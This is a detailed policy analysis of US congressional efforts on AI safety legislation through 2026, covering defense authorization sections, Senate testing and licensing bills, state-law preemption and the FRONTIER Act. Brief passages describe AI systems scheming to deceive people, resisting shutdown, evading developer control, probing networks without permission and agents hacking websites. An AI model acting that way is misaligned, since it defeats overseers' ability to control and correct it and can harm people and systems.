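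Congress set no minimum score on any test and left the department to decide what counts as good enough. This is defensible because a score written into law in 2025 could soon be too easy or irrelevant. But the section leaves important phrases undefined, including the "ultimate use case-based risk" that officials must use to decide how thoroughly to assess a model. They could interpret that phrase to include CBRN uplift, but the section doesn't require them to.

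A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The definition also excludes systems that the military has not deployed and that are used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation. If 40 Army scientists used a specialized biology model to study dangerous pathogens, the department would not have to assess the model by January 2028, even though it might be much more dangerous than an office assistant with 50,000 users.

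The deadlines are also long for a field where companies release new frontier models many times a year. The first mandatory assessments will come about two years after enactment. In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to review its purchasing process within 120 days so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how that review will fit with the guidelines the team must write under section 1533.

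The department's priorities could weaken the assessments further. Its January 2026 AI strategy says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus therefore expects that officials might apply section 1533 with less concern for safety than its wording suggests. But Congress required a briefing within 30 days of each major milestone, which will let members question the department before the final deadline.

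### Whom the provisions bind

The table sorts the AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act by whom they bind.

| What the provisions control | Main sections | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The military's own weapons | 1061 (waivers for autonomous weapons) | Defense Department |
| Government purchase, use and study of AI | 245 (biological data); 1512 (cybersecurity policy); 1532 (ban on DeepSeek and related systems); 1533 (assessment); 1534 (isolated environments for training and experiments); 1535 (steering committee); 6602–6604 (AI in the intelligence agencies) | Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
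| Private companies, through contracts | 1513 (security standards) | Defense Department, then its AI contractors |
| Private companies, through advice | 6601 (protection from theft and sabotage) | National Security Agency |
| Private investment abroad | Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act | Treasury Department, then investors |

The second row also includes many smaller provisions that promote AI in vehicle maintenance, supply chains, financial audits and other work. Kraus lists several of these alongside the safety provisions. The smaller provisions have little to do with weapons risk, so the total number of AI sections is a poor measure of how much Congress did about it.

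Section 1513 places the most direct duty on AI developers. The department must write physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI systems it uses, covering dangers such as data theft by employees and attackers who tamper with a model or corrupt its training data. It must then add those standards to its contract rules or take similar action, and companies that develop or host AI for the military would have to comply. In writing the rules, the department must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development.

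This could reduce weapons risk indirectly, because a terrorist or foreign government might steal a powerful model and remove its safeguards. But section 1513 concerns risks to the Defense Department from the technology it uses. It does not require a contractor to find out whether its model could help a customer make a nerve agent, and it places no duty on a developer that sells nothing to the department.

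Section 6601 would help a wider range of companies but require less of them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, must develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign governments and identify weaknesses in the AI supply chain. The agency's AI Security Center, which the fiscal 2025 act established in law, is responsible for this work. Unlike the security standards in Romney's bill, the NSA's guidance does not bind private companies.

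The investment law has the strongest effect on private businesses, although it targets China and other countries of concern. It sets rules for American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI. Treasury regulations already prohibit or require notice of some investments in AI systems trained with more than certain amounts of computation, and the fiscal 2026 act gave the Treasury clear authority to change those rules. Compute thresholds therefore already apply by law to investors in foreign AI companies, but not to American developers releasing a model.

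Congress also authorized much more money for this purpose than for testing AI. The investment program can receive $150 million a year for two years, about 15 times CAISI's annual funding.

None of these provisions includes the test that Amodei requested in 2023 or the one in Romney's bill. As part of the assessment method under section 1533, the Defense Department could perhaps demand CBRN test results from a company before buying its model, but it could choose not to, and the demand would work only with companies willing to sell on those terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over contract terms. A general testing law would apply whether or not a developer and the military could agree on a contract.

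### The House bill for fiscal 2027

The subcommittee print for fiscal 2027 has three main AI sections. One is the policy on autonomous weapons, another would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department, and the third would speed up the adoption of new models. The full House passed a bill that includes the incident program, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

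Incidents would include cases where an AI system caused unintended harm or operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits, as well as near misses that could have caused significant harm. For example, officials would have to report a software agent that tried to enter a network without permission, even if a guard program stopped it. This definition could cover loss of control, which Romney's bill mostly left out.

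Service members, employees and contractors could report problems in good faith without punishment. If an incident needed a department-wide response, officials would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that the fix was in place before continuing to use the system. Congress would receive an annual report from 2027 through 2031. Jeff Alstott had asked senators in 2023 for a protected way to share AI safety problems, and this program would provide one for the department's AI. An employee who discovered that a commercial chatbot could assist a biological attack would be covered only if the problem involved a Defense Department system.

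The section on faster adoption sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. The department would have to test their security, including with simulated attacks, and follow all existing testing rules. Officials would also have to consider a list of earlier AI frameworks, such as the security standards from the fiscal 2026 act. The list, which is not meant to be complete, omits the assessment method due under section 1533. If Congress enacts the section, it should specify how officials can assess a model properly and still meet the 30-day goal.

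The print would not require AI developers to test models for CBRN risk. The closest item is in its directive report language, which would direct the secretary of defense to brief the House committee by March 1, 2027, on biotechnology threats from foreign adversaries. The briefing would cover gaps in US defenses, how adversaries might use biotechnology against the country, and a strategy to counter these threats. The directive does not mention AI or require anything of AI companies.

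The Senate committee's version includes a system for deploying AI agents across the department and would authorize a separate military command for autonomous systems. Basumallik and colleagues compare the AI provisions in the two chambers' bills and mention no CBRN testing requirement in either. The related House intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would expand the NSA's AI Security Center and government-wide sharing of information about AI threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

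### Chip controls and the unfinished act

By December 2026 the most important AI fight over the defense bill was about computer chips. Lau and colleagues report that members were circulating language from four bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. A revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Other proposals would require location trackers on some chips or restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

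Records released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the final act. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates stricter AI policy, told Marketplace there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected the White House and Congress to bargain over them.

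Chip controls would partly answer Amodei's 2023 request that Congress secure the AI supply chain. They could make it harder for a Chinese developer to train a dangerous model, but would not affect what an American company releases or how people use it. The main argument for them is competition with China, and CBRN uplift is at most a secondary reason. But because they would directly restrict what private companies can sell, passing them in the NDAA would set a precedent for supporters of a CBRN test, and members could no longer say that the bill is suitable only for rules about the military.

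The fiscal 2027 act had not passed by early December. The House had approved its version on July 22. MeriTalk gives the vote as 219–206, while Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, gives it as 216–212. Both say the vote was largely along party lines. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed 50–46 on July 14 because it needed 60 votes. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's total spending, not to its AI sections.

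After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain. Spending was the hardest issue, followed by Iran. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the NDAA and the separate defense spending bill at the same time. The AI provisions therefore depended on a budget dispute almost entirely unrelated to them. If the current Congress did not finish the bill by early January 2027, it would expire, and the new Democratic majorities would decide which AI sections to include in its replacement.

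## General AI safety proposals and where they stopped

Broader AI proposals, like those on weapons risk, had sponsors from both parties, and one got further in the Senate than Mitt Romney's weapons bill. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. The Commerce Committee approved it, and it reached the Senate calendar the day before Romney introduced his bill, S. 5616. Both bills expired about two weeks later.

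| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for a U.S. AI Act, September 2023 | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Licenses for advanced and high-risk models; lawsuits for harm | Framework only |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, September 2023 | Wyden, Booker and Clarke (all D) | Assessments of automated decisions for bias and other harms | Committee in both chambers |
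| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, November 2023 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), three more from each party | Risk assessments and self-certification for sensitive uses | Senate calendar, December 2024 |
| Senate AI road map, May 2024 | Schumer and Heinrich (D), Young and Rounds (R) | Spending goals and suggestions to committees | Report with no legal force |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing program at the Energy Department | Senate committee |

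### A license for models already in use

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, six weeks after they heard Dario Amodei's forecast about biological weapons. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office mentions neither biological weapons nor any other CBRN threat. Its national security section is about using export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.

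An independent oversight body would license companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release, oversee its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general also enforce the rules.

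The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for violations of privacy and civil rights. Their proposal would have clarified that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what users post, did not protect AI. Other parts dealt with deepfakes, children, and a right to human review of automated decisions.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was much broader than the one Romney and his colleagues proposed in April 2024. The Romney group's license would have applied only to models not yet built, while Blumenthal and Hawley's named GPT-4, which was already in use. Blumenthal and Hawley also set no compute threshold, so a small facial recognition company might have needed a license. A senator who supported licensing could still object to the framework's provisions on lawsuits or Section 230.

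Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023), but he and Hawley do not appear to have turned the whole framework into a bill. In the next Congress, they introduced a bill that would let people sue over the use of their creative work and personal data. Senator Hawley's office announced it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, which still calls the 2023 text a framework.

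The framework never came to a vote, so no senator had to oppose it on the record. The general arguments against licensing applied more strongly to this framework because it had no threshold exempting small companies.

### The bill that cleared committee

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar proposed S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, which would instead have regulated AI according to how organizations used it, regardless of its computing power. As introduced, the bill set its strictest rules for "critical-impact" systems, which made important decisions about criminal justice, running critical infrastructure, or collecting biometric data without consent, and which posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

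Under the version the committee approved, an organization would have to assess the risks of such a system at least 30 days before deploying it. It would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to report to the Commerce Department. If it finished on the last permitted day, it could deploy the system 60 days before the report was due. The bill expressly barred the department from blocking a public release based on that report.

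Organizations would also certify their own compliance with testing standards. The department would write these standards after consulting a committee of industry representatives, according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), from Senator Thune's office. Large internet platforms would have to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content.

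S. 3312 would have done little about weapons. Its strictest rules applied to AI systems with uses such as policing or running a power grid, so they would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot just because it might help someone make a nerve agent. The bill would also have directed NIST to study methods for detecting "anomalous behavior" in AI systems. That research could have helped address loss of control, but developers would not have had to use the results.

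A second category, "high-impact" systems, covered decisions about access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care and insurance. Organizations using these systems would send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. Two months earlier, Democrats had proposed stronger duties for similar decisions. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, led by Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, would have required large companies to assess automated systems for bias and other harms and report to the Federal Trade Commission. It never left committee. Four Republicans sponsored disclosure rules for decisions that affect civil rights, but only Democrats led the bill that made discrimination a central concern.

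The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 by voice vote on July 31, 2024, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). The vote left no count of supporters, but there was serious disagreement over the bill. Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted" and warned that Congress could hand China the lead by burdening American companies. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports that he proposed limiting S. 3312 to uses such as critical infrastructure and national security, citing the bill's costs and its effect on innovation. The committee rejected his amendment.

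Cruz objected particularly to federal work on bias. According to MeriTalk, he criticized NIST for listing misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI. At the same markup, the committee added his "no woke AI" amendment to the Future of AI Innovation Act. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* describes the amendment as an attempt to stop agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way".

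Cruz's amendment to S. 3312 suggests that he was more willing to accept rules on security than on other subjects, but this is weak evidence because senators sometimes propose narrowing a bill they intend to oppose anyway. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter August 2 2024* (2024) reports that after the markup Cruz said he would oppose the committee's AI bills on the floor unless their sponsors changed them. That threat mattered because his objection alone could prevent quick passage by unanimous consent.

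Thune asked Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to hold a floor vote "as soon as possible". The committee did not formally report the bill until December 18, four and a half months after approving it. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill's placement on the calendar that day as the last action. In January 2025 Thune became majority leader and gained control of the schedule. But under Republican leadership, Congress made no major push for AI safeguards over the next two years, according to the AP report that WFTV carried. Thune and Klobuchar took up the issue again in talks with Cruz in 2026.

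### What the 2024 road map asked for

Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds drew on their closed forums to write the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, released in May 2024. Its largest request was for the government to reach at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI innovation as soon as possible.

They also treated CBRN threats mainly as a funding matter. If Congress passed emergency funding for AI, they wanted the defense portion to help the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI had made worse. They also wanted to fund model testing at the National Nuclear Security Administration and to support AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis, along with safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens.

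In a separate passage, the Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons. It asked committees to consider the advice of two national commissions on AI and biotechnology, including on how to keep adversaries from acquiring what they needed for an "AI-enhanced bioweapon program". The request would not have required companies to test their models.

On AI risk more generally, the group suggested that committees base rules on what models can do, and asked them to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Romney and his colleagues had given the group a detailed answer in their framework a month earlier. The group neither endorsed that answer nor explained any objection to it.

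Civil rights groups were the harshest critics. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from advocates and researchers, most of them negative. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the senators only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". IBM's chief executive, however, praised the road map.

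These critics thought the senators had avoided the issue of discrimination to keep Republican support, while Cruz thought federal agencies already paid too much attention to it. Any broad bill had to satisfy both sides or leave the issue out.

### The Energy Department testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley tried again on September 29, 2025, with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Weapons are only one of its concerns. The bill would provide for collecting data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming by an AI system to deceive people, threats to critical infrastructure, and "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations or other adversaries of the government. The term also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

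The weapons language in S. 2938 is vaguer than Romney's. The bill does not define weaponization or mention CBRN, and it is unclear whether a lone American who wanted to poison a crowd would count as an adversary of the government.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes a system that resists shutdown, which S. 5616 did not cover, and one that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, the second phrase would include a chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator asked for 200. The Energy Department would have to decide which failures were worth studying.

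The department would have 90 days to open its testing program. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to participate and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and other details. Testers would try to get past a system's safeguards as a sophisticated attacker would, and the developer would receive a formal report of the results. Anyone who failed to cooperate, or who released a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum fine in S. 5616.

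A developer who cooperated fully could release a model even if testers found it dangerous, because the bill sets no passing grade and gives the department no express power to forbid the release. Dean Ball's description of the bill as a federal "veto point" therefore overstates what the text provides. He may have been partly right in practice, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and the department could keep asking for more material. Chemical Facility Security News, a specialist blog, similarly argued in its *Review* (2025) that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation. It also pointed out that the bill provided no new money.

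The bill would give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

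S. 2938 lists a wider range of dangers than S. 5616, but it also would not cover a small autonomous agent, because both bills use the same compute threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a resolution that became law.

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, the sponsors presented the bill as a way to protect national security, civil liberties and workers. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action.

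In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. By then they were relying on events that had little to do with CBRN weapons. Groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites, which the senators wrote had "removed lingering doubts" that such agents could damage computer networks. They added that companies' own evaluations were not enough. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun warning publicly about existential risk.

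House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess lasting until after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The Senate could still have voted on the bill, but the bill had little chance of becoming law that autumn.

### The fight over state laws

From 2025 on, AI legislation also became caught up in a dispute over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that blocking their laws without a federal replacement would leave people with less protection.

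In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Republicans chose that bill because special budget rules let the Senate pass it without 60 votes. Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with him and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

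Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The vote shows that the Senate would not accept this version in that bill, but it does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI or opposed preemption in general.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, and Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single national standard. Democrats objected, as did some Republicans and many state officials, and Congress left preemption out of the final act. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act.

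This gave members who wanted preemption a reason to refuse new federal duties without it, and members who opposed preemption a reason to insist on strong federal duties first. A broad AI bill made a deal harder because it overlapped with state laws on hiring, privacy, children and deepfakes.

### Why the proposals stopped

The earlier proposals expired before the main fight over preemption began, so preemption cannot explain why they failed. S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so preemption was not its direct problem either, but members seeking a larger bargain had little reason to pass the bill separately.

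The calendar explains more of what happened to S. 3312. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) gave the bills a very slim chance of passing during an election year, though Schumer had mentioned possible openings in September and December. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) suggested that some provisions could go into the defense act. Leaders therefore had some time and a possible vehicle, but gave priority to other business. Lack of time is a poor explanation for what happened to S. 2938, which its sponsors introduced 15 months before that Congress ended.

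Opposition from industry is harder to judge, since much lobbying is private. In public, companies supported several of the milder measures. BSA, a trade group for software companies, urged Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, one of the main ideas in S. 3312. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which also died in 2024. Backing a bill on voluntary standards committed them to little, and it does not show that they would have accepted the license in the 2023 framework.

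President Biden's administration asked lawmakers to write AI policy, so the threat of a veto does not explain why proposals failed in 2023 and 2024. President Trump's opposition became a major obstacle in 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill just as Trump was moving away from Biden's emphasis on safety (FedScoop, 2025).

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame Schumer's private forums, which they had opposed from the start. They argue that without public hearings, neither voters nor reporters understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. That may have weakened public pressure for a law. But S. 3312 stalled even though it had sponsors from both parties and went through an open markup.

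Disagreement about substance explains more, particularly about which harms deserved federal rules and how much power officials should have. The four Republicans on S. 3312 supported a bill that would have imposed a wide range of duties but prevented the Commerce Department from stopping a release. Romney and Moran supported a much narrower bill that would have let the department prohibit one. Hawley was an exception who supported both broad rules and a license, but he had long been one of the Senate's harshest critics of large technology companies. Limiting a bill to weapons and cyberattacks seems to have made a stronger government power acceptable to the other Republican sponsors, though it did not bring the proposal closer to a vote.

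## The 2026 negotiations over a binding catastrophic-risk bill

In September 2026, three senators tried to agree on a bill that would let the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI model. John Thune, the majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule. Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which would mark up the bill, and Amy Klobuchar was the leading Democrat in the talks. Romney's 2024 bill had sponsors from both parties, but none of them controlled the committee or the floor, as Cruz and Thune did. The three senators were working on biological and nuclear threats, which members of both parties already took seriously. Their talks were the best chance so far for concern about weapons to get a binding law through the Senate, but they stalled before the end of the month.

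### A bill about biological and nuclear threats

On September 9, Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The same day he said on ABC's *The View*, "This is scary stuff" (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). The narrow subject suited Cruz, who in 2024 had tried to limit the Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill to uses such as critical infrastructure and national security.

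Congress was unusually alarmed that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that unnamed sources had told Semafor his resignation was a large part of the motive for the Senate bill. It can't be the whole explanation, because Cruz had already scheduled a committee markup for before the August recess and then cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Aides also told Roll Call that the new bill built on the one Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in 2024 (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

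On September 10, Gold reported that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, she reported disagreements over how far it should go but still considered it the most likely vehicle for action that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

### The reported terms

The negotiators published no text of the bill. Most of what is known about it comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously to Reuters, and everything they described was still under negotiation. The table separates their accounts from senators' public statements.

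| Term | Who described it |
|---|---|
| The bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats | Cruz, on the record |
| Developers would have to work with government experts to verify and test models | Klobuchar, on the record |
| Developers would owe a "duty of care" | Two unnamed Senate aides |
| The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of precautions and send auditors to test products | An unnamed Senate aide and an unnamed lobbyist |
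| The government could block the release of some unsafe models | An unnamed Senate aide and another unnamed source |
| Federal courts would have a role in any decision to block a release | An unnamed Senate aide and an unnamed lobbyist |
| States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | Two unnamed Senate aides |

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against causing harm. Under the version one aide described, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". A company would probably meet the duty if it tested its model for biological uplift and fixed the problems it found, and would probably fail it if it never tested. Most real cases would be harder to judge. For example, two competent companies could disagree about whether a model that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests is safe enough. Reuters'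 *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what the negotiators meant by "reasonable".

Romney's bill relied on a government-designed test instead of a duty of care. A duty of care is easier to keep current because Congress doesn't have to amend the law when a new danger appears. But it lets each company choose its own precautions, and officials then have to show that the company chose badly.

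The power to send auditors would partly make up for that, because officials would not have to rely on the company's own test results, whereas under Romney's bill they would have. The department would need many more experts for these audits than its small testing unit had.

Rozen reported that companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, but that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If the department could issue an order that took effect at once, a company would have to keep its model off the market while it sued. If the department first had to persuade a judge, the company might be free to release the model in the meantime.

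Limiting the bill to weapons could only partly help the negotiators, because it would still preempt some state laws. It would leave alone state laws on hiring, deepfakes and children, which had made a deal on broader bills more difficult. But one aide said the risks that states could no longer regulate would include the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so a weapons bill would compete directly with some of the most important state AI laws.

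### Cantwell and the question of who tests

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations but had given the senators feedback. On September 9 she wrote on X that "meaningful legislation" would require scientists and experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons.

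She listed almost the same dangers as Cruz, plus cyberattacks, but Roll Call reported that she opposed a "light-touch" approach and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a Senate speech on September 15, she called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards", and told colleagues to stop saying that the industry could do what it wanted.

Stan described the dispute as a fight over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said publicly that developers would "work with government experts", which could mean that a national laboratory tests every model before release, or that a company tests its own model and discusses the results with officials. Cantwell's version has a practical advantage for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a private company may not be able to tell whether its model's answer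 is right. The laboratories would need enough staff and computers to test models without delaying every release, which Cantwell's post did not address.

A week later, on September 16, advocacy groups made similar demands in a letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for compulsory independent audits and for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. They warned senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". A duty of care that let each company choose its own precautions would probably not have met their minimum demands. The groups cited the summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' warnings as their reasons, and did not mention biological or nuclear weapons.

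### Opposition from the president and the speaker

On September 14, Trump rejected new AI rules. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Reuters took this to mean he would not sign a bill setting new rules. According to the Hindustan Times, Trump had earlier said he favored kill switches and other AI safety measures, so his position on kill switches was less settled than these posts suggest.

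His claim about existing power was partly right, since his administration had restricted the release of some models in June without a new statute. But no law required testing for weapons risk, so a company could stop cooperating if the administration lost interest.

Trump also argued that the industry's leaders were asking for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He was responding to calls from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others to slow development. The Senate bill would not have slowed AI development in general, but neither Trump nor House Speaker Mike Johnson distinguished it from a slowdown. On September 15 Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and warned that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

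Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race. This was the clearest Republican argument for a narrow bill, but he wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution that would reach a vote, citing the short time left and other priorities. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disliked Trump's description of AI danger as a "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

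The negotiators had little time. The House planned to meet for one more week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for about three.

### The standstill

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He said he was frustrated that a markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress in January. The same day, Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that called for 45 days of access to AI models before their release.

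It isn't clear which term caused the talks to fail. Cruz and Klobuchar publicly agreed on the subject, and both wanted some federal role in overseeing the risk. No named senator confirmed that the three had agreed on the duty of care, the power to block a model or preemption. Stan's account suggests that testing was the main dispute. Preemption is another likely cause, because Cantwell and the advocacy groups tied it to the strength of the federal rules, and any bill would need Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

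In a third account, the financial news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and it is unclear from the headline whether the dispute came before or after the September talks. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* describes a discussion draft that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers. The draft used the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as the House's FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

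If Punchbowl's sources were right, a company that had warned about biological weapons since 2023 helped delay a bill on that subject. That would be surprising but not contradictory, because a developer can want regulation and still object to a vague duty, an unlimited power to block its products, or rules it considers too weak.

### The FRONTIER Act in the House

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July they turned one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Republicans Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott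 Franklin of Florida and Democrat Scott Peters of California among the other sponsors, and shows the bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

#### What counts as catastrophic

Besides its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, the bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives printed it, lists what a model would have to do to create a catastrophic risk:

- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon;
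- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight;
- act without meaningful oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the first item concerns weapons. For example, an AI agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts on its own could qualify if the losses might exceed $1 billion, even though no weapon was involved. An agent that refused to shut down would qualify only if the refusal created a foreseeable and material risk of death, injury or damage on the required scale.

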